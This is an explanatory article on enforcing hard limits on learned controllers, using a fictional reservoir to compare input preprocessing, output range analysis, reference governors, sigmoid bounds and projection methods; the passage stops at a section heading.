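# Enforcing hard limits on learned controllers: input preprocessing, constrained training and shielding

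## What a hard limit asks of a learned controller

A controller is a rule, now usually a computer program, for choosing what to do to a system next, based on regular measurements of it. For example, a thermostat switches a boiler on and off, and a dam's control program sets how much water leaves the reservoir each day. Engineers have long written such rules by hand or derived them from equations. To make a learned controller, a computer instead adjusts the numbers inside a flexible function, often a neural network, until the function performs well over many trials. The result can outperform hand-written rules, but it is in effect a long formula with fitted coefficients, and nothing in the formula guarantees that its output will stay within a legal or physical limit in every situation.

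A *hard limit* is a condition that must hold at every step, not just on average. If the law requires a minimum flow in the river below a dam, a high flow in May does not make up for a dry riverbed in August. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, call meeting such limits "non-negotiable" for real-world deployment and consider it a serious difficulty for classical controllers as much as for learned ones.

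### State, action, policy, reward

Reinforcement learning and control theory, the two fields that study this problem, share a few concepts. The *state* is the set of variables that describe the system at one moment, such as the amount of water in the lake. The *action* is the command that the controller sends to the system (which engineers call the plant), such as the volume to release today. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. The *dynamics* describe how the state, the action and any disturbances produce the next state. Disturbances are outside influences that the controller does not choose, which for a dam are mostly the weather.

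Reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number that scores each step. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The learning program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts the policy towards those that scored well. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) provides such a simulator for a dam, built from the records of Lake Como in northern Italy. The policy's inputs are the lake's level, a moving average of past water demand and two numbers that encode the time of year, and its output is the day's release. The reward penalises unmet demand, overflow, letting the lake fall too low, releasing more than anyone needs and requesting a release outside the permitted range. A policy trained with a standard learning algorithm on 52 years of the record did better over the next 13 years than simple rules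 such as always releasing the same mid-range amount.

The word *input* has two meanings in this subject. To a machine-learning researcher, it means what goes into the network. *Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management*, by Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues, uses "policy inputs" in this sense for storage, inflow and date. In much of control theory, the input is the command that goes into the plant, and the notation table of Vernade and colleagues has a single row for "Action / control input". An "input constraint" in a control textbook is therefore a limit on the release, not on the data the network receives. From here on, *input* means what the policy reads, and *action* means the command to the plant.

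### An example reservoir

One small, fictional reservoir will serve as the example for comparing the methods, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Volumes are in million cubic metres and time is in days, so a release of 1 is a steady flow of about 11.6 cubic metres per second.

| Quantity | Symbol | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at the start of the day | $s$ | at least 10 (dead storage), at most 100 (capacity) |
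| Release during the day | $a$ | at least 1 (legal minimum), at most 8 (outlet capacity) |
| Inflow during the day | $q$ | none; the controller knows it before it chooses $a$ |

Dead storage is the water that lies below the outlets and has to stay in place. The dynamics are a water balance:

$$s_{\text{next}} = s + q - a$$

Giuliani and colleagues use the same balance, with evaporation subtracted from the inflow, for the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, which has an active storage of about 6 billion cubic metres. The example makes the problem easier by assuming that the operator knows today's inflow, when real operators have a forecast at best. This removes all uncertainty about today, so any remaining difficulty must come from later days.

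The *feasible set* consists of the actions that meet every limit at the present step. Tomorrow's storage must be at least 10, so the release can be no more than $s - 10 + q$, and the feasible releases form an interval:

$$1 \le a \le \min(8,\; s - 10 + q)$$

With 50 in storage and an inflow of 2, any release from 1 to 8 is allowed. With 15 in storage and an inflow of 0.5, the upper end drops to 5.5. If storage and inflow together are less than 11, the upper end falls below 1 and the interval is empty. Capacity affects the interval only in a flood, when storage and inflow together exceed 101. The lower end then rises from 1 to $s + q - 100$, because the excess must be released.

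Salaorni and colleagues' Lake Como simulator has an interval of the same kind, which it recomputes every simulated hour from the lake's level. It clips the policy's action to this interval, moving any value outside it to the nearer end. The default minimum release is 5 cubic metres per second, but when the level falls to −0.5 metres, both ends of the interval become zero. Just above that level, across a range of about three millimetres, the simulator's formulas give a maximum release smaller than the minimum.

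### Tuning a policy by simulating it

Much of the work on reservoirs uses a form of learning called direct policy search. It has three steps, which go round in a loop. The designer picks a family of functions with adjustable parameters; a simulator runs the policy through a long series of inflows, historical or synthetic, and scores the whole run; an optimiser changes the parameters and tries again. For the example reservoir the family could be as plain as

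$$a = \theta_1 s + \theta_2 q$$

with two parameters to tune. For Hoa Binh, Giuliani and colleagues used networks with five inputs (storage, the previous day's inflow, the flow of two neighbouring rivers, and the date as a sine and a cosine). A network of theirs with ten neurons has 71 parameters. Their optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate parameter sets, ranks them and recombines the better ones.

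The older method, stochastic dynamic programming, computes the long-run value of every combination of state and action on a grid. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method becomes impractical beyond two or three reservoirs. Direct policy search avoids the grid, but it has no theoretical guarantee of finding the best policy, and it can do no better than the best policy in the family the designer chose. It still outperformed dynamic programming on Hoa Binh, with power production and flood damage as the two objectives.

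Suppose the search settles on $\theta_1 = 0.05$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$ for the two-parameter rule. With 60 in storage and an inflow of 4, the rule releases 5, which is sensible. With 15 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, it releases 0.85, which is below the legal minimum for the river, although the reservoir could have supplied up to 5.2. If days like that turn up ten times in 50 simulated years, they are about one day in 1,800 and barely change the average score. A larger network would be more flexible and might fit those days too, but it would still have been judged only on the days in the simulation.

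### Kinds of limit

The minimum release and the outlet capacity limit the action, while dead storage and storage capacity limit the state. The water balance links these limits, since a minimum on tomorrow's storage also sets a maximum on today's release. This is why the feasible set could include all four.

Limits also differ in the stretch of time over which they apply. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit, most of which start from a cost $c$ that measures how bad a step is. The most popular caps the expected total:

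$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the budget and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. A much stricter version applies at each step separately and demands certainty:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

The cumulative version is much weaker than the per-step version. Let the cost be 1 on any day when the example reservoir breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, ignore the discount, and set a budget of five days a year. The cumulative version is satisfied by a policy that leaves the river short on five days every year, and also by one that breaks no limits in nine years out of ten but breaks them on 50 days in the tenth. Neither policy satisfies the per-step version with $\xi = 0$.

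With a *soft limit*, the designer discourages violations or budgets for them but leaves them possible. An expected-cost budget is a soft limit, and for some purposes it is the right choice. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out, where each bit of consumption is acceptable as long as the total stays low. They call the same formulation "misaligned" with the goal when any violation is a catastrophe, and point out that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses it anyway, typically with a budget of 25 in one widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They instead set the budget to exactly zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of a violation is zero at every step. This turns a soft limit into a hard one in theory, but a training algorithm may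 not reach zero.

The chance constraint lies between these and caps the probability of any violation over the whole period. That probability is never greater than the expected number of violations, a fact Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations. If the reservoir is expected to break a limit on 0.01 days a year, the chance of any violation in a year is at most 1%. That may well be good enough for a river authority, but a chance constraint is still a soft limit.

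Dam modellers tend to enforce limits on the release strictly but only penalise violations of limits on the water level. In the Lake Como simulator, clipping enforces the minimum release, while a lake level that is too low only lowers the score. Di Girolami, Gaïgi and colleagues (2026), in *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change*, make the same division in a model of a hydroelectric mountain dam. During dry spells, the manager may choose only controls that meet a minimum outflow. A water level that is too high or too low adds a penalty to the objective, and overtopping, when the water reaches the maximum level, ends the problem with a large fixed penalty.

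### Enough water for later

That division makes sense because a designer can enforce a limit on the action by looking at the action alone, for example by replacing a proposed 0.85 with 1. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same in electricity grids, where restricting the range of actions is straightforward and the main challenge is keeping the next state within its limits. Grids are difficult because their physics is complicated, whereas the reservoir's physics is one addition and one subtraction, and the difficulty comes from how its state changes over time.

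Suppose that in a dry season 0.5 flows in each day and storage starts at 30. The feasible releases run from 1 to 8, and a policy whose reward favours delivering water may well choose 8. That leaves 22.5, and releasing 8 again the next day leaves 15. On the third day the policy releases 5.5, the most then feasible, and storage falls to 10. On the fourth day it can release only 0.5 without drawing on dead storage, but the law requires 1. Every earlier release was feasible on the day the policy made it. If the policy had released 1 a day from the start, storage would have fallen by 0.5 a day and the minimum flow would have lasted 40 days. Releasing 8 on the first day and 1 a day after that shortens this to 26 days.

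In practice, then, the minimum release mostly requires keeping enough water in storage, even though it looks like a limit on the action. One comparison is enough to check whether an action meets it today, but whether the controller can meet it in six weeks depends on how much it releases now and how much rain falls in between. The feasible set contains no information about either. The actions that keep the limits achievable at all later steps, under stated assumptions about the inflow, form a smaller set called the *safe action set*.

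Releasing as little as possible does not work in general, because storage also has an upper limit. Di Girolami and colleagues modelled rainfall as clusters of storms separated by long dry spells, then strengthened the clustering, which makes both floods and droughts worse. A fuller lake helps in a drought but raises the risk of flooding. With the parameters they tried, flood risk mattered more, so the best water level fell even though shortages became more likely.

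Amid concern about drought on the Colorado River in 2026, federal officials adopted a two-year plan for Lake Powell after it reached a record low in August. The plan aims to keep the lake from dropping below an elevation of 3,510 feet, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. It includes low releases from the lake and cuts for downstream users, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump admin finalized a short-term Colorado River plan* (2026). The surface stood at 3,518 feet at the end of September, according to Trapnell's *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (2026). The 3,510-foot line is a soft limit because it is a goal, whereas the dam physically needs the lake to be at 3,490 feet to generate electricity.

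### Where a designer can enforce a limit

The designer can intervene at five places between the measurements and the gates of the dam. The designer can change the policy's inputs, such as by supplying the storage above dead storage instead of the total. The last stage of the network can have a form that produces only permitted releases. Training can penalize violations or limit their total. A separate component, called a shield or safety filter, can check each proposed action at run time and block or change the unsafe ones. The network can also leave the gates to a trusted conventional controller that already keeps within the limit, and only adjust that controller's settings. These options can be combined. Among the methods that Su and colleagues review, those that correct or block actions can guarantee a hard limit, while penalties during training can only make violations less likely. Even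 the guarantees depend on a model of the plant, and Su and colleagues warn that a limit that holds in theory may fail in the field when the real system differs from that model.

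## Changing what the controller reads

Designers nearly always preprocess a network's inputs, mostly to make training easier. Preprocessing cannot enforce a limit unless something also acts on the output, because a network can turn any input into any output. For example, even if the storage figure leaves out the water that the law reserves for the river, the policy can still release too much or too little of that water.

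### Scaling and logarithms

In the example reservoir, storage runs from 10 to 100, while inflow is below 10 on most days. Inputs of such different sizes slow training down. Each unit of a network passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an *activation function*, commonly tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for sums well below −1 or well above 1. Large inputs can push this sum onto the flat parts, where changing a weight barely changes the output, so the training algorithm gets little information about how to adjust it. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, therefore divide each state variable by the largest magnitude they expect, which puts every variable between −1 and 1. For the reservoir, $z = (s - 10)/90$ similarly scales storage to between 0 and 1.

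Logarithms help with a variable like river flow, which is small on most days and very large on a few. In raw units, inflows of 0.2 and 0.5 are much closer together than inflows of 4 and 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gap within each pair is the same because the ratio is 2.5 in both, so the network can more easily distinguish a dry day from a very dry one. Designers usually add a small constant first, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

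Both transformations are reversible, so a policy that reads the transformed numbers can still compute any action it could have computed from the raw numbers, including illegal actions. The two-parameter rule from the previous section, $a = 0.05s + 0.5q$, released an illegal 0.85 with 15 in storage and an inflow of 0.2. Written in terms of $z$, the rule becomes $a = 0.5 + 4.5z + 0.5q$, and it still releases 0.85. Hu and colleagues similarly prove that their stability conditions hold for the scaled system exactly when they hold for the original one. Their controller stays within its actuator limits only because they put a tanh at its output.

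### Reserving the minimum release

A more ambitious transformation replaces raw storage with the water that is left after setting aside dead storage and today's minimum release. Call this the free water:

$$w = \max(0,\; s - 10 + q - 1)$$

The policy reads $w$ and decides how much of it to release on top of the minimum:

$$a = 1 + f(w), \qquad 0 \le f(w) \le \min(w, 7)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, clipped at both ends. With 15 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, the free water is 4.2, so the release lies between 1 and 5.2, exactly the feasible range. As long as at least 1 is available above dead storage, three of the four limits hold for any network weights. The release is at least 1 because $f$ is never negative, it is at most 8 because $f$ is at most 7, and it leaves at least 10 in the reservoir because $f$ is at most $w$.

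The formula does not account for the reservoir's capacity. With 98 in storage and an inflow of 6, $f = 0$ gives a release of 1 and leaves 103 in a reservoir that holds 100. Raising the lower end of $f$ to $\max(0, w - 90)$ fixes this if the outlets can carry the excess.

The changed input contributes nothing to the guarantee, as two variations show. Suppose the network reads $w$ and its output goes straight to the gates as the release. If it learns to output $0.2w$, it releases 0.84 when $w$ is 4.2, which is too little. If instead the network reads raw storage and inflow, but the designer still limits its output to between 0 and $\min(w, 7)$ and adds 1, the whole guarantee still holds. The guarantee comes from bounding $f$ and adding the reserve back. Both are operations on the output, which the next section covers.

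The choice of input affects how well the policy performs. Free water combines storage and inflow into one number, which makes the function simpler to learn but discards information. Storage of 15 with an inflow of 0.2 gives the same $w$ as storage of 11.2 with an inflow of 4. The policy has to treat these two cases alike, even though it could release more in the second, because a river that runs high today will often run high tomorrow.

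Zaniolo, Giuliani and Castelletti (2021), in *Policy Representation Learning for multiobjective reservoir policy design with different objective dynamics*, automated the choice of inputs for a policy that sets water releases from Lake Como. Their method starts with a policy that reads only storage and the date. It compares the policy's releases with those of an ideal policy computed from all future inflows, adds the forecast that best accounts for the difference, and repeats. The candidate forecasts had horizons of 1 to 200 days. Policies with the added forecasts eased the conflict between flood protection and irrigation and were more robust in tests that included ten unusually dry or wet years. The forecasts were perfect, so real ones would help less. A separate function, not the choice of inputs, enforced the legal and physical limits by correcting each release after the policy had chosen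 it.

The reserve formula fails when less than 1 is available above dead storage. With 10.3 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, only 0.5 is available. Free water is 0, so the formula gives a release of 1, which would take storage down to 9.5. If the outlets cannot reach water below dead storage, the river gets only 0.5. The policy cannot respond to the shortage because $w$ is 0 whether the reservoir has exactly 1 to spare or nothing.

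The formula also sets aside only one day's minimum. In the dry season from the previous section, a policy that always releases the most the formula allows still runs out of water on the fourth day.

### Outside the training range

The readings so far have been similar to those in the policy's training data. When a flood is larger than any in training, the training data no longer determine the network's output, which then depends largely on its activation functions.

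The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network's output is therefore made up of straight pieces, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the training range under idealised training, and its experiments find the same for other depths and widths. A radial-basis network adds up bell-shaped bumps, each responding only near its own centre, so its output returns to a constant far from all the centres. Networks built from tanh or the similar sigmoid function level off, as *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports.

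The three made-up policies below all release 7 at an inflow of 10, the highest in their training data, and then part ways.

| Network | Release | At inflow 10 | At inflow 14 | At inflow 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $1 + 0.6\max(0, q)$ | 7.0 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Radial-basis | $1 + 6e^{-(q-10)^2/16}$ | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Saturating | $1 + 6.22\tanh(q/5)$ | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The ReLU policy soon commands a larger release than the outlets can carry, which does little harm in a flood because the gates open fully. The radial-basis policy is far worse because it closes the gates as the flood grows. These shapes are only a rough guide for newer activation functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, although GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows on one side of zero and flattens on the other.

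Hydrologists have tested this on networks that predict river flow from the weather, and a reservoir policy may well take such predictions as input. These are usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry a memory from day to day and pass it through tanh and sigmoid functions. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and then fed them artificial storms. The largest flood in the training data was 183 millimetres a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole catchment, but the trained networks could not predict more than 73. The last layer multiplies numbers between −1 and 1 by fixed weights and adds up the results, so the weights set a ceiling. In practice the networks never predicted more than 60, even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days.

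The networks had therefore failed to fit floods that were in their own training data. Only 66 days in the record, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 millimetres, so missing them barely affected the average score. A larger network trained on American rivers as well reached 110 millimetres, well short of the floods in its training data. Baste and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model. In the three catchments with the strongest runoff, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than a 50-year storm. The LSTMs' predicted peak flow rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. On ordinary days, however, the LSTMs were slightly more accurate than the hybrid.

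Results from real floods are more mixed. Baste and colleagues cite an earlier American test that left the largest floods out of training. The LSTM predicted the most extreme events better than one conventional model and only slightly worse than another. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) found in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* that an LSTM tested on well-studied American basins had a median error of 59.4% in the height of floods rarer than once in 100 years. A model with built-in water-balance equations reduced that error by about a third, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The choice of training data matters too. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a network for the Mississippi below Vicksburg that severely underpredicted the 2011 flood. Its developers had followed standard practice and held back part of the earlier record for validation.

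Forecasts that a controller reads can also be wrong in droughts. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM on artificial weather. Over two years without rain, it predicted a steady 0.3 millimetres of river flow a day. A policy that read this forecast in a long drought would rely on water that would not arrive. When they added 526 millimetres of extreme rain, the LSTM turned only 35 millimetres into river flow, whereas a simple model with exact water conservation turned at least 56% of such rain into flow. They had to use substitutes for some of the network's usual inputs, so the operational system may do better.

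Li and colleagues also tested five versions of a network whose structure forces it to conserve water. All five balanced the water budget almost perfectly, but each failed two to six other tests of physical behaviour. Like the reserve formula, the structure guaranteed only the property its designers had built in.

### Clipping to the training range

A designer can keep a network from extrapolating by clipping its inputs, which means replacing any reading outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. Consider a ReLU policy with two units, trained on inflows up to 10:

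$$a = 1.2 + 0.05\max(0,\, s - 20) + 0.2\max(0,\, q)$$

If storage is 93 and a broken inflow gauge reads 100, the policy sets a release of 24.85. Clipping the reading to 10 reduces the release to 6.85.

But clipping treats a real flood the same way as a broken gauge. Suppose storage is 93 and the inflow really is 14. The reservoir must release at least 7 to stay within its capacity. With clipping, the policy reads the inflow as 10 and releases 6.85, which leaves storage at 100.15, just over the limit. Without clipping, it would have released 7.65 and stayed below the limit. More training will not help while clipping is in place, because the policy reads every inflow above 10 as 10 and cannot distinguish 14 from 10. Any component that calculates how much water must be released therefore needs the raw reading.

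Clipping each input separately also does not ensure that the network was trained on the combination. Storage of 95 and an inflow of 0.1 might each be common but never have occurred on the same day. Li and colleagues note that six weather and soil variables with ten levels each have a million combinations, of which 40 years of daily records can cover at most 1.5%.

### Proving a limit over a box of inputs

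Clipping does make it possible to guarantee that a network's output is acceptable for any reading, because it confines the readings to a known box, here storage from 10 to 100 and inflow from 0 to 10. The designer then has to prove only that the output is acceptable everywhere in that box. The search for such a proof is called *output range analysis*. In the two-unit policy, the release rises with both storage and inflow, so it is lowest (1.2) when both are at their minimum and highest (7.2) when both are at their maximum. The policy will therefore never order a release below the legal minimum of 1 or above the outlet capacity of 8.

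In a larger network, some weights are positive and others negative, so the extremes can be anywhere. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, find them with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit and $y$ the unit's output. A switch $t$, either 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$ describe the unit exactly:

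$$y \ge p, \qquad y \le p + Mt, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le M(1 - t)$$

These conditions force $y = p$ when $t = 0$, so the unit is on, and $y = 0$ when $t = 1$, so the unit is off. The solver looks for the input in the box that gives the largest output. If it proves that this output is within the limit, no input in the box can break the limit. The search is hard because $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Karg and Lucia demonstrated the method on a network with ten units and two inputs. Networks built from tanh need other solvers, and Hu and colleagues note that those solvers also need a bounded region to work on.

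The proof covers only the command, not its effect on the lake. The policy that let storage reach 100.15 always kept its commands within the proven range of 1.2 to 7.2. The real inflow of 14 was outside the box, and the proof applied only to the clipped reading of 10. Dry days cause a similar problem even inside the box. With 10.5 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, the policy orders 1.24 when only 0.7 is available. The proof doesn't rule this out because the analysis checked two fixed limits, while the available water changes daily.

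To cover the real state, Karg and Lucia run another program that includes the plant's dynamics. It finds every state that the system can reach in one step from a given set and checks that all of them lie in the same set. If they do, the same argument applies to the next step and to every later one. Their system is linear and has no disturbances, but the check extends to the reservoir if the designer assumes a range of inflows. With the two-unit policy, the water balance becomes

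$$s_{\text{next}} = s - 0.05\max(0,\, s - 20) + 0.8q - 1.2$$

This also rises with storage and inflow, so checking the corners is again enough. An inflow of 1.5 keeps a storage of 10 at exactly 10, and an inflow of 6.5 keeps a storage of 100 at exactly 100. If inflow stays between 1.5 and 6.5 every day, storage therefore never leaves the range from 10 to 100. The proof does not apply on a day with an inflow of 14, and clipping the reading to 6.5 would not make it apply, because all 14 still flow into the lake.

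### Reference governors

The *reference governor*, an older method from control engineering, does take the real state into account. Many plants already have a conventional controller that steers some quantity towards a target, known as the reference. The governor changes the target this controller reads and leaves the controller itself unchanged.

Suppose that an automatic gate controller for the reservoir reads a storage target $g$ and releases the day's inflow plus a fifth of any storage above the target:

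$$a = q + 0.2(s - g)$$

Each day, storage then closes a fifth of its gap to the target. With storage and the target both at 50 and a steady inflow of 2, the operator asks for 80. If the controller received that number directly, it would compute a release of −4. The governor instead moves the target only part of the way from its previous value $g_{k-1}$ to the requested value $r_k$:

$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - g_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

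It picks the largest $\kappa$ for which a simulation of the controlled plant, with the new target held constant, meets every limit. Here the release stays at or above 1 only if the target is at most 55, so $\kappa = 1/6$. The next day storage is 51 and the target can rise to 56. The target keeps rising by 1 a day until it reaches 80, and the river stays at its legal minimum during that time.

The guarantee depends on being able to choose $\kappa = 0$, which keeps yesterday's target. Yesterday's simulation showed that this target was safe for all later days, so keeping it is safe today, and the same holds tomorrow. This requires a stable loop, an accurate model and a safe starting point. The simulation must also be finite, so the governor requires the system's final settled state to meet the limits with a small margin. *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems* (Ayubirad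 and Ossareh, 2024) explains that a finite simulation is then enough, and uses one that lasts two to five times as long as the system takes to respond.

If the inflow drops to 1.5 on the second day, the old target of 55 is no longer safe, because it leads to a release of 0.7. The target would have to drop to 53.5, but the governor can only choose values between 55 and 80. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) describes this failure for governors whose model changes during operation. Their version searches all targets in a wider range and, if none is safe, picks the one with the smallest predicted violation. It worked in three simulated examples, but they offer no guarantee. A designer who can bound the disturbances in advance can instead use a robust governor, such as the one in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the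 Robust Reference Governor* (2025), which keeps the same update rule but accounts for the disturbances in its predictions.

The controller behind the governor can be a neural network. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) proposes a governor that replaces an unsafe target with the closest one for which the network is proven to bring the system to rest.

Finding $\kappa$ can take several simulations of the plant at every step, which is slow when the plant is complicated, so Ayubirad and Ossareh replaced the governor with a network trained to imitate its decisions from examples. The network is fast but loses the guarantee, because a small error can put the target on the wrong side of the limit. If a network returned 56 instead of 55 on the first day of the reservoir example, the target would still be between 50 and 80, but the river would get only 0.8.

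Their remedy is to correct the network's answer before using it. They simulate the plant once with the network's target $v_n$ and record $\hat{y}_n(j)$, the amount by which the plant exceeds the limit at each future step $j$. They also calculate the sensitivity $S(j)$, which is how fast that amount changes as the target changes. The corrected target $v$ must then satisfy

$$\hat{y}_n(j) + S(j)(v - v_n) + \tfrac{M}{2}(v - v_n)^2 \le 0$$

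where $M$ now bounds the error from treating a curved response as a straight line. The reservoir loop really is linear, so $M = 0$. The shortfall on the first day is 0.2 and the sensitivity is also 0.2, which gives $0.2 + 0.2(v - 56) \le 0$. The largest target that meets this is 55, the one the full governor would have chosen.

Ayubirad and Ossareh prove that the correction restores the guarantee if $M$ is large enough. However, it is hard to calculate a value that is certain to be large enough, and such a value may make the governor very cautious. They suggest tuning $M$ in simulations or experiments until the violations stop, in which case the guarantee depends on how thorough those trials are. Their later paper, *A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2025), applies the same kind of correction to a network that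 plans several targets ahead for the air supply of a car's fuel cell. The resulting governor performed almost identically to the full optimisation and was 23 times faster in the worst case. It enforces soft limits rather than hard ones, because it can exceed them at a high penalty so that it can still choose a plan when none meets them all.

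## Building the limit into the network's output

The last layer of a network can produce any number, so the designer adds one more step that turns this number into a permitted action. For the example reservoir, let $z$ now stand for the network's raw output, and let "low" and "high" be the ends of the feasible interval. The release is

$$a = \text{low} + \sigma(z)\,(\text{high} - \text{low}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

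The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $z = 0$. With bounds of 1 and 8, $z = 0$ gives a release of 4.5, $z = 5$ gives 7.95 and $z = -5$ gives 1.05. Because $\sigma(z)$ is always between 0 and 1, the release stays within the bounds whatever the network's weights. The limit therefore holds even for an untrained network and for readings far outside the training range.

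The bounds change daily with storage and inflow. With 15 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, they are 1 and 5.2, and $z = 0$ now gives 3.1. Most reinforcement learning software already has a version of this step for fixed bounds. As *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) explains, it uses tanh, the same curve stretched to run from −1 to 1.

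The guarantee holds only if the bounds are correct and the interval contains at least one release. If the gauge shows 20 in storage when there is only 15, the formula allows releases up to 8 when only 5.2 is available. With 10.3 in storage and an inflow of 0.2, the upper bound is 0.5 and the lower bound is 1, so the interval is empty. The formula still returns a number. At $z = 0$ it gives 0.75, which breaks both limits because it is too little for the river and takes storage down to 9.75. The program therefore has to check that the interval is not empty before it uses the formula.

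A smaller drawback is that the sigmoid approaches its ends without reaching them. In a drought, the best release is often exactly the legal minimum. A network that outputs $z = -5$ every day releases 0.047 too much per day, which adds up to 1.9 over 40 days, or nearly two days of minimum flow.

### Two dams with a shared limit

Sigmoids are less convenient when a limit involves several actions at once. Suppose two dams stand on tributaries of the same river. Each can release between 0 and 4, and the law requires a total of at least 3 below where the tributaries meet. A sigmoid for each dam keeps its release within range, but the pair can still produce releases of 0.5 and 1.5, which total only 2. On a graph with one dam's release on each axis, the permitted pairs form a square with one corner cut off along the line $a_1 + a_2 = 3$.

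For two dams, the designer could still use sigmoids by setting the releases one after the other. If the first dam releases 0.5, the second can release between 2.5 and 4. Finding each successive range takes much more work when there are many actions and many limits. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, judge that one method of this kind requires too much computation when the limits change with the state, because it has to recompute the ranges every time.

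A more general approach lets the network propose any pair, then moves the proposal into the permitted set. *Projection* picks the closest permitted pair. The proposal (0.5, 1.5) falls short by 1, and the closest permitted pair is (1, 2), which adds 0.5 to each dam.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a cheaper alternative called α-projection. Their network assigned arriving airport passengers to screening teams, with a hard cap on the risk of missing an attacker. The method fixes a point $y_0$ inside the permitted set and moves the proposal $y$ towards it in a straight line, stopping as soon as every limit holds:

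$$a = \alpha y + (1 - \alpha)\,y_0, \qquad \text{with the largest permitted } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

With $y_0 = (3, 3)$, the total release is $2\alpha + 6(1 - \alpha)$. This is at least 3 when $\alpha$ is at most 0.75, and setting $\alpha = 0.75$ gives (1.125, 1.875). Each linear limit gives a bound on $\alpha$ by one division, and the smallest bound applies, so the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

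The result is slightly farther from the proposal than (1, 2), but Shah and colleagues argue that this does not matter if the step is in place during training, because the network can learn to propose (1, 2) itself if that is the best pair of releases. The choice of $y_0$ matters more. If it were (1.5, 1.5), which lies on the line where the total is exactly 3, every proposal with too small a total would become (1.5, 1.5). Shah and colleagues use the *Chebyshev centre*, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, which for the two dams is about (2.54, 2.54). Their permitted set never changed, so they computed the centre once. When the set changes with the state, the method needs a new interior point each time.

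Kasaura and colleagues proposed *radial squashing*, which extends the tanh formula to sets of this kind. It draws a line from a centre $c$ through the proposal $y$ and finds the point $b$ where the line crosses the edge of the set. It then places the action between $c$ and $b$:

$$a = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert y - c\rVert}{\lVert b - c\rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

The proposal (0.5, 1.5) is 1.33 times as far from (3, 3) as the edge is. The tanh of 1.33 is 0.87, so the action lies 87% of the way to the edge, at (1.37, 2.02). Radial squashing also moves proposals that were already acceptable:

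| Proposal | Projection | α-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (1.125, 1.875) | (1.37, 2.02) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2.13, 2.13) |

In exchange, different proposals always lead to different actions, which helps training, as a later section explains. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, prove this for a closely related formula. They also work out the cost of never reaching the edge. If the best action lies on the edge, the network's raw output would have to grow without limit to reach it. For an output of bounded size, the loss exceeds the best possible value by at most

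$$L\,(1 - r)\,\bar t$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change, $\bar t$ is the distance from the centre to the best action, and $r$ is the largest fraction of the way to the edge that the output can reach. The extra cost is therefore small if the network can produce large outputs.

### Projection inside the network

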